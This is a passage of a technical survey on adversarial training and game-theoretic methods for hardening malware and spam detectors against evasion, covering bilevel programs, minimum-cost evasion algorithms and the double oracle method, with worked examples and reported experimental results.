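### Attacks that training did not include

Retraining on EvadeML made the detectors highly robust to that attack, but this amounts to training on a small part of R. Tong and colleagues tested the same detectors against other attacks.

MalGAN uses a neural network to choose features to add to a malicious file. Most of the EvadeML-trained detectors with binary features had 0 per cent robustness against it, while detectors trained with conserved features had 100 per cent robustness in every case. The researchers did not build PDF files from MalGAN's vectors, but they consider the attack realistic because an evader could add the corresponding objects to a document. Those additions might have side effects, since adding a path also turns on the features for the shorter paths leading to it, so the 0 per cent may overstate the attack's success on real files.

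Another attack starts from harmless documents and hides a malicious script inside. A test used 376 such documents, all confirmed malicious in the sandbox, and they evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors. Some also evaded the classifiers that relied only on conserved features. The script sat in a path missing from the feature list, so the feature meant to mark the malicious function was 0 even though the function was intact. A feature is therefore conserved only across the attack methods its designers considered.

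A last attack exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction to hide the conserved features. It cut detection to 0 per cent for the classifier based only on those features and to 30 per cent for the EvadeML-trained version of the numerical PDFRate. The detectors retrained on unrestricted feature vectors still caught 100 per cent, and the flag version retrained with conserved features caught 98 per cent. These detectors had learned to use many other features, so hiding the conserved ones was not enough.

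The feature-space model thus protected against attacks it had not been trained on, while training on EvadeML's variants protected mostly against EvadeML. The extra vectors in F, including some that no program can produce, covered parts of R that one realistic attack did not reach.

### The same comparison on Android

Results on Android apps were much less favourable. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (Berger, Dvir and colleagues, 2022) used the same retraining scheme, again with 40 malicious files for retraining and 100 for testing. The three detectors were DREBIN, a neural network that used DREBIN's features, and MaMaDroid, which reads how often an app's code passes from one family of functions to another. The paper compared training on real edited apps with training on vectors from two feature-space attacks, random noise and the local search that Tong and colleagues had used. The table shows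 the percentage of edited malicious apps that each version caught.

| Detector | What the real attack changes | Original | Trained on noise | Trained on local search | Trained on the real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | Strings and API calls | 65 | 69 | 80 | 90 |
| DREBIN | Constant strings | 80 | 85 | 78 | 92 |
| DREBIN | All permission requests | 42 | 55 | 53 | 88 |
| DREBIN | Some permission requests | 47 | 53 | 59 | 84 |
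| Neural network | Strings and API calls | 77 | 78 | 74 | 80 |
| Neural network | Constant strings | 84 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| Neural network | All permission requests | 61 | 62 | 50 | 88 |
| Neural network | Some permission requests | 59 | 63 | 51 | 81 |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| MaMaDroid | Code structure, guided by statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

These figures come from the paper's text, which differs from its summary tables by up to three points in most cases. For the neural network trained on the attack on all permission requests, the text gives 88 per cent but the summary table implies 77. Small differences between versions of a detector therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear. Feature-space training hardly helped against attacks on permissions, which DREBIN weights heavily, and the local search made the neural network worse there. Feature-space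 training did not help MaMaDroid at all. Moving code within an app shifts many of MaMaDroid's features together, while the modelled evader changed them in steps of 0.01 without regard to how they move in a real app.

Training on real attacks also had limits. DREBIN trained on one attack was usually more robust to the others, by as much as 45 points. But after the neural network was trained on either of the string attacks, its detection rate for apps with altered permissions was 5 to 7 percentage points lower than the original network's. The string attacks contain no information about permissions, so training on them could not be expected to improve detection of those apps.

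Li and colleagues, who built the PAD detector, were more optimistic and found that side effects mattered little on a refined version of DREBIN's features. That fits the box they trained against, which covers the vector an edit produces whatever its side effects. A model with a tight limit on the number of changes could miss that vector. Li and colleagues also chose their own feature set, whereas the code that Pierazzi and colleagues borrowed sometimes had enough side effects to make an app look worse. The two results are compatible, since an evader who can estimate the side effects will discard the unhelpful pieces of code and use the rest.

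### Why unrealistic vectors sometimes work

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the comparison in three fields with the same method and tried to find out what made the difference. One field was network traffic from botnets (collections of hijacked computers), where the realistic attack, FENCE, changes traffic features only in ways that real traffic allows. Detectors hardened in feature space with PGD vectors caught all of FENCE's output on three datasets, although every PGD vector broke the rules that real traffic obeys. Without hardening, the detectors had caught 0, 85 and 71 per cent.

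Training on feature-space examples failed to harden a Windows malware detector against a realistic attack. The detector was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. The attack was AIMED, a genetic search that edits the program file and checks in a sandbox that it still works. Before retraining, the detector caught 76.25 per cent of AIMED's variants. Dyrmishi and colleagues retrained it separately on examples from each of four attacks, made from 1,500 malicious files. Training on AIMED's own examples raised the detection rate to 95.24 per cent, while training on examples from PGD, a feature-space attack, raised it only to 76.83 per cent. Examples from a genetic search in feature space lowered the rate slightly, to 75.35 per cent, or to 75.75 per cent when the search followed rules about valid programs. Using 6,000 examples instead of 1,500 made no difference to the feature-space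 results.

In text classification, training on misspelled words partly protected models against attacks that swap words for synonyms. On film reviews, accuracy under one such attack was 5 per cent for the original model, 9 per cent after training on misspellings and 18 per cent after training on synonyms.

The authors explain the differences by comparing the direction and size of each attack's changes and the features it altered. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The PGD and FENCE changes had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.97 and were close in size. Both attacks altered the same feature most, the number of bytes sent through one particular port. On Windows malware, the similarity between AIMED and each feature-space attack was only 0.39. On average, AIMED moved files 42 times the distance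 to the nearest program that the detector correctly classed as benign, while the other attacks moved them 0.01 to 0.02 times that distance.

Every vector from the constrained search obeyed the validity rules, but the search changed only the features that record how often each byte value occurs. AIMED altered 266 other features in every file, most of them related to API imports. PGD's traffic vectors were all impossible and still protected the detector. How closely the training vectors resembled the ones the evader would use therefore mattered more than whether they could exist. This fits the bounds, which require F to contain R but don't require the vectors in F to be possible.

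A random forest has no useful gradient, so Dyrmishi and colleagues made the PGD examples with a separate neural network trained on the same data. The substitution weakens the comparison because it may explain some of PGD's failure, though it can't explain why the two genetic searches also failed.

The explanation is also available only afterwards, because a defender needs some real attacks to measure similarity against. By then, the defender may be able to train on those attacks directly. The main obstacle is the time needed to generate them. AIMED took 45 seconds per example, about 22,650 times as long as PGD.

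### Training on the edits themselves

The evader has to deliver a working program, but the defender only needs the feature vector that such a program would have, so it doesn't need to solve the inverse feature-mapping problem. If the defender can specify how an edit changes the features, including side effects, it can train on reachable vectors without building any malware.

*How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) tests a component of a commercial antivirus product by editing the reports it reads rather than the programs themselves. The reports list what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it opened and the API calls it looked up, so this is dynamic rather than static detection. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chose which entries to add or replace. It could add any kind of entry and replace any kind except API calls, but it could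 not remove entries. When a change affected other parts of a report, the software updated those too. By the paper's formula, rebuilding and rerunning a program after each change would have taken between about 3.6 and 14 years per training session, while editing the reports took 45 hours on average.

For 15 rounds, they alternated between training the agent to evade the detector and retraining the detector on the agent's successes. They then tested the final detector by training a new agent from scratch against it, on files they had kept aside. The table shows how often this agent evaded the version of the detector that separates malware from benign programs.

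| Training | Up to 1,000 changes | Up to 2,000 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 80.2% |
| Gradient-based, in feature space | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| On the agent's edits | 0.0% | 1.6% |

These limits are generous, because an average report has about 1,000 entries. Accuracy on unaltered reports was 99.0 per cent before training on the edits and 99.1 per cent after. Against a second version of the detector, which also classified malware by family, the agent's success rate fell from nearly 100 per cent to 0.5 per cent or less.

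Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also prove that a detector resists a given set of edits with probability p exactly when the best possible agent has an expected reward of 1 − p. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the agent earns 1 for an evasion and 0 for a failure. The theorem doesn't show how close a trained agent comes to the best possible one. If an agent never evades the detector, the detector may be robust or the agent may have searched badly. Testing with a fresh agent makes the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out.

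The fresh agent also used the same kinds of edit as the agent that had trained the detector, so F and R were the same set in this test, which is the best case for the defender. The paper excludes removing behaviour and changing source code, on the grounds that a realistic attacker modifies the compiled program. Malware authors who write their own code can do both, and their programs may have reports outside F. The malicious samples came from only three families, chosen because they show their harmful behaviour without a network connection, so the near-zero rates may not hold for malware that needs one.

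## Committing to a detector when the evader replies with a discrete edit

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their hardened detector by fixing it and then training a new agent to evade it. Deployment usually follows the same order. A vendor ships a detector, and an evader who owns a copy or can submit files to it keeps editing until the malware passes. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues therefore let the classifier move first in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (2025).

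The evader is also quicker than the vendor. Pierazzi and colleagues edited most of their apps in under 100 seconds each, whereas a vendor has to train a new detector, check its false alarms and distribute it. A simultaneous-move game is a better model when the vendor keeps the detector on its own servers, restricts queries and updates it often, so the evader has to guess which version it will face.

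### The game as a bilevel program

Let uᵢ(w, e) be the evader's payoff from using edit e on file zᵢ against the detector w. Its best responses form the set

Sᵢ(w) = { e ∈ E(zᵢ) : uᵢ(w, e) ≥ uᵢ(w, e′) for every e′ ∈ E(zᵢ) }

and the defender solves

minimise L(w, e₁, …, eₙ) over w, subject to eᵢ ∈ Sᵢ(w) for every i

This is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem whose constraints contain another one. The loss is ambiguous if some Sᵢ(w) contains several edits. The optimistic form resolves such ties in the defender's favour, and the pessimistic form assumes the reply that harms the defender most (*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems*, 2026).

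Suppose a detector has one adjustable setting w between 0 and 1. The evader gains 1 − w from edit A and w from edit B. The defender loses 1 − w if the evader uses A and 2 if it uses B.

| w | Evader's reply | Defender's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | A | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.6 |
| 0.49 | A | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | A or B | 0.5 or 2 |
| 0.51 | B | 2 |
| 0.8 | B | 2 |

The loss falls towards 0.5 as w rises towards ½, then jumps to 2. If ties are resolved in the defender's favour, the optimum is w = ½, with a loss of 0.5. If they are resolved against the defender, no optimum exists, because w = ½ gives a loss of 2 and, for any w below ½, moving slightly closer to ½ reduces the loss.

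The defender does much better if it can commit to w first. If both players moved at once, it would lose 2 in every Nash equilibrium, because its best response to an evader who used A even occasionally would be w = 1, and the evader would then switch to B. A defender who commits to w = 0.49 loses only 0.51, but it must keep w there once the evader has settled on A, even though raising it would look like an improvement.

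Game theorists often assume that the evader breaks ties in the defender's favour, because the defender can shift its commitment slightly and make the evader strictly prefer the reply the defender wants. The earlier example of randomised commitment did this by using a probability of 0.41 instead of exactly 0.4. In practice the defender doesn't know the evader's payoffs exactly, so it needs a wider margin. If B's payoff to the evader might be up to 0.1 higher than the defender thinks, w has to stay below 0.45, which raises the loss to about 0.55.

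### Why gradients do not help

When the evader's choices are continuous, its reply can move smoothly with the detector. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (2026) studies an evader who alters a vector x to bring the prediction w·x̂ close to a target t while keeping x̂ close to x. With squared penalties and a weight γ on the distance, the best reply is

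x̂ = x + w · (t − w·x) / (γ + ‖w‖²)

A learner can differentiate this formula to account for how changing w will shift the reply. However, according to the paper, the resulting bilevel program is non-convex, and such problems are NP-hard in general.

With finitely many edits, the evader's reply stays the same within a region of detectors and switches at the boundary. Its derivative is zero inside a region and does not exist at the boundary. In the example, the slope of the defender's loss is −1 everywhere below ½, so it does not indicate that the loss jumps at ½. Gradient descent that starts at w = 0.2 and moves 0.07 at each step reaches 0.48 and then 0.55. It stops there because the slope is 0, even though the loss is 2, the worst possible value.

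Smoothing the evader's behaviour makes gradients informative again. Suppose the evader chooses at random, with odds of exp((2w − 1)/0.1) to 1 in favour of B. The expected loss is then smooth, with its minimum near w = 0.34. Against an evader who always takes the edit with the higher payoff, this setting loses 0.66, which is 0.16 more than the lowest loss the defender could approach. That extra loss may be acceptable if the payoffs are uncertain.

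The jump in the loss disappears in a zero-sum game. Suppose the defender lost w under B instead of 2, so that its loss always equalled the evader's payoff. Its loss would be the larger of 1 − w and w, which falls to 0.5 at w = ½ and then rises again. The reply still switches abruptly from A to B, but at the switch both edits do the same damage. In general, the worst-case loss is the maximum of finitely many functions of w, so it is continuous if each of them is. The 0–1 loss still jumps, because the verdict does. Tie-breaking doesn't matter either, since replies that are equally good for the attacker are equally bad for the defender. The optimistic and pessimistic forms therefore have the same value, although *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025) holds that only the pessimistic form is meaningful in a zero-sum game between a defender who guards targets and an attacker.

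For general-sum games, one could find an exact solution by minimising the detector's loss separately in each region and keeping the best result. If the evader's payoff is linear in w, each boundary between two edits is a hyperplane. Every file's reply is fixed inside a region, so the loss of a linear detector with a convex loss function is convex there. The difficulty is that the number of regions can grow quickly with the number of weights. A thousand files with two edits each produce 1,000 boundaries, which divide the space into at most 500,501 regions if the detector has two weights, but the maximum is above 10²³ if it has ten.

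### How hard it is to compute the reply

Any method for this game must also compute the evader's reply to a given detector. This is easy for a linear detector with known weights if every change carries the same penalty. The evader makes the available changes in order of how much each lowers the score, largest drop first, until the file passes.

When edits have unequal costs, choosing among them becomes a knapsack problem, in which one picks items with different values and weights under a weight limit. Suppose a file scores 5, the detector flags scores above 0, and the evader has three possible edits.

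| Change | Lowers the score by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 |
| Y | 3 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 2 |

An evader who picks edits in order of effect uses only X, at a cost of 5. Picking them in order of effect per unit of cost gives Y and then X, at a cost of 7. The minimum-cost evasion is Y and Z, at a cost of 4.

The NP-hardness proof of Dalvi and colleagues is a reduction from the knapsack problem, but they also gave a practical algorithm. Let C(i, g) be the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least g using only the first i changes, where change i has cost cᵢ and lowers the score by aᵢ. Either the evader skips change i or it makes it:

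C(i, g) = min{ C(i − 1, g), cᵢ + C(i − 1, g − aᵢ) }

The cost is 0 if g is zero or less, and infinite if g is positive and no changes remain. In the example, leaving out Z gives a cost of 5 (X alone). Including Z gives a cost of 4, which is 2 for Z plus the minimum cost of lowering the score by the remaining 3 (2, using Y). The algorithm rounds scores to a grid, and its running time grows with the number of grid steps times the number of feature values. For 22,761 binary features and a gap of 1,000 steps, that is about 46 million operations per file. The problem is therefore hard only in that the algorithm eventually becomes slow as the scores need more digits of precision.

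Dalvi and colleagues could also rule out many files without running the algorithm. If no change lowers the score by more than 1.5 per unit of cost, closing a gap of 5 must cost at least 3.33, so an evader who gains less than that from evasion will not change the file.

### What Lowd and Meek proved

In Lowd and Meek's model, the evader sees only the detector's verdicts. The NP-complete problem there is deciding whether a given feature of a linear classifier has a sign witness, a pair of Boolean vectors that differ only in that feature and receive different verdicts. This problem is narrower than finding the minimum-cost evasion.

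The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to exactly a target. For the numbers 3, 5 and 9, the detector has three features with those weights, a fourth feature with weight 0.5, and a threshold equal to the target. If the target is 8, the vector with only the first two features scores 8 and passes, but adding the fourth feature puts it over the threshold. If the target is 10, no combination of the first three features scores exactly 10, so the fourth feature never changes a verdict. A general method for finding sign witnesses would therefore solve every subset-sum problem.

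An evader can evade without answering this question. Lowd and Meek's algorithm starts from any vector that passes the detector and treats it as the original malicious vector plus a list of changes. It undoes any single change that isn't needed, then looks for two changes that it can replace with one new change, and repeats both steps until neither shortens the list.

If every change costs 1, the result costs at most twice the minimum. To see why, suppose the cheapest evasion lowers the score by the required amount G with m changes. Its best change must lower the score by at least G/m. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped with more than 2m changes. None of them is superfluous, so if one is left out, the rest lower the score by less than G. Those remaining changes include at least m pairs, so some pair lowers it by less than G/m. Replacing that pair with the best change of the cheapest evasion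 would still leave a vector that passes, and the algorithm would have found this replacement. (The full proof also handles changes that the two evasions share.)

The argument depends on equal costs. Li and Vorobeychik later wrote that the guarantee covers weighted costs and that finding an evasion is NP-hard, but the 2005 theorems are narrower on both points.

Lowd and Meek tried the algorithm on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Half of its evasions changed at most 17 per cent more words than the minimum, and the worst changed 50 per cent more. With a vocabulary of 23,000 English words, it needed a median of 261,000 queries for one filter and 119,000 for the other. Shorter word lists cut this to between 9,000 and 25,000. In 16 per cent of runs against one filter and 28 per cent against the other, the search failed at the start because it found no word that changed the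 verdict.

The guarantee also holds for a malware evader who can only add features, if the evader starts from a version of its own file that passes the detector and every combination of additions leaves the file working. The second condition fails in the first section's example, where two edits together broke the program.

*Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) represents the permitted edits as a graph. Each node is a version of the original, and each arrow is an edit with a cost, which may be a sum of money. The lowest-cost evasion is then a shortest path, which the paper finds with A* search. A* always continues from the version with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost, and it is guaranteed to find the lowest-cost evasion if the estimate is never too high. Kulynych and colleagues obtain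 such an estimate by letting the evader make fractional changes. For example, if a file's score must fall by 5, each change costs 1 and no weight exceeds 2 in size, the estimated remaining cost is 2.5. They prove the guarantee for costs that measure the distance between feature vectors, and they tested the method on detectors of Twitter bots and on classifiers that identify which websites a person visits.

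### Li and Vorobeychik's evaders

Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) turned the bilevel problem for a linear detector into a single mixed-integer linear programme. Their 2018 article extended this formulation to two models of the evader.

In the budget model, which generalises Lowd and Meek's, the evader looks for the lowest-cost vector that passes and keeps its original vector if that costs more than its budget. In the trade-off model, it minimises the sum of the detector's score and the cost of the changes, so it keeps making changes after the file passes as long as each lowers the score by more than it costs. Suppose a file scores 1 and three changes, each costing 0.5, lower the score by 2, 1.5 and 0.3. In the budget model the evader makes one change, because either of the first two is enough to pass. In the trade-off model it makes both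 and ends with a score of −2.5.

Both models need a cost function. The usual one adds up the changed features, which overstates the effort of replacing one feature with an equivalent. If a spammer writes "cash" instead of "money", two features change, at a cost of 2, although the message means the same. Li and Vorobeychik therefore assign to each feature i a class Fᵢ of features that can stand in for it, and define the cost of turning x into x′ as

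c(x′, x) = Σᵢ min { aᵢ |x′ⱼ − xᵢ| : j ∈ Fᵢ and x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ }

where aᵢ is the importance of feature i to the evader. If "money" and "cash" are in the same class and both have importance 1, deleting "money" costs 1 and adding "cash" next to it also costs 1, but swapping one for the other costs nothing. Li and Vorobeychik point out that the same thing happens with malicious scripts, because different Unix commands can do the same job.

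Substitution makes it risky to train on a few highly informative features, because the evader can switch to an equivalent that the detector ignores. On Enron emails, Li and Vorobeychik found that the detector needed more features to reach its lowest error when the evader responded than when it didn't. One remedy they tried replaces each class of equivalent features with a single feature that is 1 if any member is present. This often beat Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg prediction games on the Enron emails, but did relatively poorly on the Ling-spam collection. Merging is probably not enough for malware either, since EvadeML almost always evaded Hidost, a PDF detector that merges similar paths.

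### The mixed-integer program

The program works with a list of candidate vectors T₁, T₂, … that the evaders might use. It has three main groups of variables:

- the detector's weights w, which are real numbers;
- a selection variable zₐᵢ for each candidate a and malicious file i, which is 1 if the evader uses Tₐ for that file and 0 otherwise;
- a variable rₐ for each candidate, which is 1 if Tₐ passes the detector and 0 if not.

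The costs cₐᵢ and the indicators Qₐᵢ, which are 1 if the candidate is within budget for that file, are known in advance. For the budget model, with a positive score meaning malicious, the score of file i after the evader's reply is

sᵢ = Σₐ zₐᵢ w·(Qₐᵢ Tₐ + (1 − Qₐᵢ) xᵢ)

The defender minimises

Σⱼ max(0, 1 + w·bⱼ) + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − sᵢ) + δ Σₖ |wₖ|

where the bⱼ are the vectors of benign files and the last term favours detectors that use few features. The constraints make the selection variables describe a best response:

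- Σₐ zₐᵢ = 1, so the evader chooses exactly one candidate for each file.
- (2rₐ − 1)(w·Tₐ) ≤ 0, so rₐ is 1 for candidates with negative scores and 0 for those with positive ones.
- zₐᵢ ≤ rₐ, so the chosen candidate passes. (The program printed in 2018 lacks this condition, which the accompanying description implies.)
- Σₐ zₐᵢ cₐᵢ ≤ c_bᵢ + M(1 − r_b) for every candidate b, so the choice costs no more than any other candidate that passes. M is a large constant that switches the constraint off when r_b is 0.

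In the trade-off model, the score enters the evader's costs and the constraints on rₐ are unnecessary.

Some of these expressions multiply a weight by a yes-or-no variable, which a linear programme doesn't allow. Li and Vorobeychik replace each product z·wₖ with a new variable m and four inequalities:

−Mz ≤ m ≤ Mz and wₖ − M(1 − z) ≤ m ≤ wₖ + M(1 − z)

The first pair forces m to be 0 when z is 0, and the second forces m to equal wₖ when z is 1, so the replacement is exact for whole values of z. It is very loose for fractions. With M = 100, wₖ = 1 and z = ½, m can be anything from −49 to 50. Solvers use bounds from fractional solutions to rule out branches, and bounds this loose rule out few of them, which is probably part of why the method is slow.

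The full program is far too big to solve, because thirty binary features have about a billion possible vectors and each vector needs its own variables for every malicious file. Li and Vorobeychik reduce the number of files by sorting them into 100 clusters and treating each cluster's average as one evader. In their tests, 80 to 100 clusters gave close to the lowest error and saved a lot of time. But the average of several binary vectors is usually fractional, so these evaders start from vectors that no real message has.

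Constraint generation reduces the number of candidates. The method starts with a random list of candidates and solves the program. It then computes each representative evader's reply to the resulting detector, adds the replies to the list and solves the program again. It stops when the list no longer grows.

### Where the exact method falls short of exact

Li and Vorobeychik called the result "locally optimal" in 2014 and "optimal" in 2018. The 2014 description is safer, even if the evader's replies are computed perfectly.

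| | Evader's payoff, detector 1 | Defender's loss, detector 1 | Evader's payoff, detector 2 | Defender's loss, detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Edit B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If the list contains only A, detector 1 appears to lose 1 and detector 2 appears to lose 0.5, so the program chooses detector 2. The evader's best response to detector 2 is A, which is already on the list, so the method stops. But against detector 1 the evader would have used B, and the defender would have lost only 0.2. This can't happen in a zero-sum game, because adding candidates to the list can't reduce any detector's loss. In a general-sum game it can, because the evader may prefer a new candidate that does the defender less harm.

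Ties cause another problem, because the solver chooses the selection variables to minimise the defender's loss and so picks, among evasions of equal cost, the one that hurts the defender least. This is the optimistic form, and it is usually justified by arguing that a small adjustment of the weights would make the evader prefer that evasion. The argument fails in the budget model, where costs don't depend on the weights. For the file that scores 1, the two changes that lower the score by 2 and by 1.5 have the same cost and give hinge losses of 2 and 1.5, but the program counts only 1.5. Ties like this are common when features are binary and all changes have the same cost. They don't affect the 0–1 loss, since the file evades detection either way, but they do distort the objective that the defender trains on.

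The evader's replies are often computed approximately. For the budget model, Li and Vorobeychik use a generalised version of Lowd and Meek's algorithm. For the trade-off model, they use the same kind of local search as Tong and colleagues. The local search can stop at a poor solution, but they found that restarting it from a few random points nearly always reached the best one.

### Results on spam, and the limit on features

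The 2014 experiments used the Enron emails, Ling-spam and a collection of internet advertisements. The simulated evader had a change budget of 5 or 20 and could send 5 or 10 queries. In every case, the mixed-integer method had a clearly lower error than an ordinary support vector machine and two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg game. It also spread its weight over more features as the evader's query budget grew, without being instructed to. In 2018, Li and Vorobeychik again reported a significant advantage over these methods, and over a support vector machine with a form of regularisation that theory links to robustness.

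These comparisons somewhat favour the mixed-integer method because the simulated evader behaved as that method assumes, whereas Brückner and Scheffer designed their game for an evader who can move to any real-valued vector. The results do show that a defender gains from modelling binary features and limited budgets when the evader faces them. It is less clear whether real evaders compute such good replies. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter, and found that the people were much less successful than the optimising evader.

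The method's greatest limitation is the number of features it can handle. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen put this at 10 to 30, and the 2018 article puts it at "dozens". On the Enron emails with 30 binary features, a method that repeatedly retrains on evasions did nearly as well and ran much faster, while the ordinary support vector machine was far easier to evade. Because images of handwritten digits have 784 features, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen used them only to test retraining.

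All three papers mention malware as an application, but none tested a malware detector. Even the smallest PDF detector in Tong and colleagues' study had 135 features. Cutting a detector to 30 features would make the exact method feasible, but Li and Vorobeychik's experiments showed that such cuts help the evader.

### Newer bilevel methods

Recent work has concentrated on ties between the evader's best responses and on keeping the evader realistic. Benfield and colleagues solve the pessimistic problem, in which the learner minimises its loss against the most harmful of the adversary's best responses, and they require the altered data to stay similar to the original. In their example, a spam email says an account has been compromised. Rewording it barely changed its numerical representation (cosine similarity 0.992). A string of meaningless letters had a similarity of only 0.735, but the classifier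 rated it as even more legitimate, so an unrestricted adversary would have preferred it. Requiring a similarity of at least 0.9 rules it out.

Benfield and colleagues trained on the earliest 2,000 messages in an email collection and the earliest 2,000 reviews in an Amazon collection, and tested on later years. Their classifier beat ordinary logistic regression in every test year and did better on average than earlier bilevel methods. But they reported results with the best settings for each year, which a defender could not know in advance. The adversary could alter at most ten training examples.

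The method doesn't extend directly to program edits, because it needs derivatives with respect to the adversary's data, and those don't exist for binary features. It turns the bilevel problem into a system of equations containing these derivatives and finds solutions that need not be global optima. The adversary's data are vectors of 512 real numbers, and nothing guarantees that an altered vector corresponds to an actual email.

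*Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* likewise assumes that both players choose from convex sets. One could satisfy that assumption by letting the evader choose probabilities over a fixed list of edits, but its best response would still switch abruptly from one edit to another as the detector changed, so the defender's loss would jump as it does in the example with edits A and B. The 2026 work on co-evolving Windows malware and detectors keeps the edits discrete in a bilevel problem and is closer to what a malware defender needs.

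## Computing equilibria by adding one best response at a time

Li and Vorobeychik kept their mixed-integer program small by starting from a few candidate evasions and adding the evader's replies round by round. The same idea works for both players. The procedure first solves a small game between a few detectors and a few edits. Oracles then search for a detector or an edit that does better against that solution, and whatever they find is added to the game, which is solved again. The procedure stops when the oracles find nothing better, but the solution may not be an equilibrium of the full game if their search missed a better detector or edit.

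### The double oracle method

McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, developed the double oracle method for a robot that must cross a building while an opponent places sensors to watch it. Listing every route against every combination of sensors takes too much memory, but each player can compute a best response to the other's mixed strategy. The method needs only these best responses, and it applies to any finite zero-sum game.

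The table extends the earlier game between two detectors and two edits. It gives the percentage of files that get through.

| | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C | Edit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Detector 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 40 |
| Detector 3 | 70 | 50 | 10 | 60 |

The method keeps a list of detectors and a list of edits, which can each start with a single entry. A round has four steps:

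1. Solve the game restricted to the two lists. The solution is a mixture p of detectors and a mixture q of edits.
2. Search all detectors for the one that loses least against q. An evader who plays q always gets at least this much, so the game value can't be lower.
3. Search all edits for the one that gets the most files past p. A defender who plays p never loses more than this, so the game value can't be higher.
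4. Stop if the two bounds differ by less than a chosen ε. Otherwise add the new detector and the new edit to the lists.

Starting from detector 1 and edit C, the method takes three rounds:

| Round | Detectors | Edits | Solution | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | C | 1 against C | 10 (detector 3) | 100 (edit B) |
| 2 | 1, 3 | B, C | 3 against B | 0 (detector 2) | 70 (edit A) |
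| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | A, B, C | 1 and 2 mixed, A and B mixed | 37.5 | 37.5 |

After two rounds the game value must lie between 10 and 70, since the first round's lower bound still holds. In the third round the bounds meet at 37.5, and the probabilities are the same as in the earlier two-by-two game. Edit D never entered the calculation, and detector 3 and edit C ended up with probability zero.

If the method stops with a gap below ε, the worst-case loss of the defender's mixture exceeds the game value by less than ε. The pair (p, q) is also an ε-equilibrium, because its loss lies between the two bounds and so neither player can gain more than the gap by deviating.

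If the game is finite, the method always stops. Each round in which an oracle returns a new strategy adds to at least one list, and there are only finitely many strategies to add, so eventually both oracles return strategies already on the lists. Since p and q are an equilibrium of the restricted game, no listed detector does better against q than p does, and no listed edit does better against p than q does. Both bounds then equal the loss at (p, q), and the method stops. In the worst case, it solves the full game.

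The double oracle method usually stops long before it has added every strategy. On a map of 94 by 79 cells with 136 possible sensor placements, McMahan and colleagues needed 2,835 seconds to solve the whole game as one linear programme and 10.5 seconds, over 30 rounds, with double oracle. They attribute part of the largest gaps in running time to the solver running short of memory. The robot's oracle was a fast, standard shortest-path search, yet finding routes still took at least 90 per cent of the running time. In a malware game, the defender's oracle has to train a detector, which would probably take longer.

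### How many rounds it can take

The evader's joint strategies multiply with each extra file, so the proof that the method ends sets no practical limit on the number of rounds. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially. Its proofs concern games played over several moves and depend on which best response the oracle returns when several are equally good.

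Ties can matter just as much in a detection game. Suppose the evader can add up to 1,000 strings to a file, and detector t, where t runs from 0 to 1,000, catches every file with at most t added strings. The defender's best choice is t = 1,000, because this example ignores false alarms. The lists start with t = 0 and no added strings. If each oracle returns the smallest winning choice, the evader adds one string, the defender raises t to 1, the evader adds a second string, and so on for about 2,000 rounds. If the oracles return the largest winning choice, the method stops in the third round. If they choose at random among the winning choices, it takes fewer than ten rounds on average.

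The slow case is the one to expect in malware detection, because most attack tools look for the smallest change that evades. *Perturbing Best Responses in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) studies oracles that add noise to the payoffs before choosing a best response. This reduces the number of rounds, in some cases to a logarithmic number on average, but adding the noise takes a lot of computation.

### When the oracle misses an edit

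Both bounds assume exact oracles. Suppose the evader's oracle never tries edit B. From the same starting point, the method adds detector 3, then edit A, then edit D, and stops with a mixture that runs detector 1 five times in six and detector 3 otherwise. Both bounds equal 26.7 per cent, so the method reports an exact equilibrium. But edit B gets 91.7 per cent of files past this mixture. The defender would do better running detector 2 all the time, which lets through at most 60 per cent.

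The result is an oracle-relative equilibrium, in which neither oracle can find an improvement, although a better search might. If the defender's oracle overlooks a good detector, the final mixture may be worse than necessary, but the upper bound is still the true worst case for that mixture. Overlooking an edit in the evader's oracle is more serious, because the upper bound is then wrong and the error cannot be detected from the calculation.

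Exact oracles are rare for real detectors. The defender's oracle must minimise the loss on edited files, weighted by the evader's probabilities, and no practical method guarantees the minimum for neural networks or tree ensembles. The evader's oracle must find the edit that does best against several detectors at once. Sorting changes by how much they lower the score finds the best edit against one linear detector when all changes are equally hard to make, but two detectors may rank the same changes in opposite orders.

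### Retraining on every past evasion

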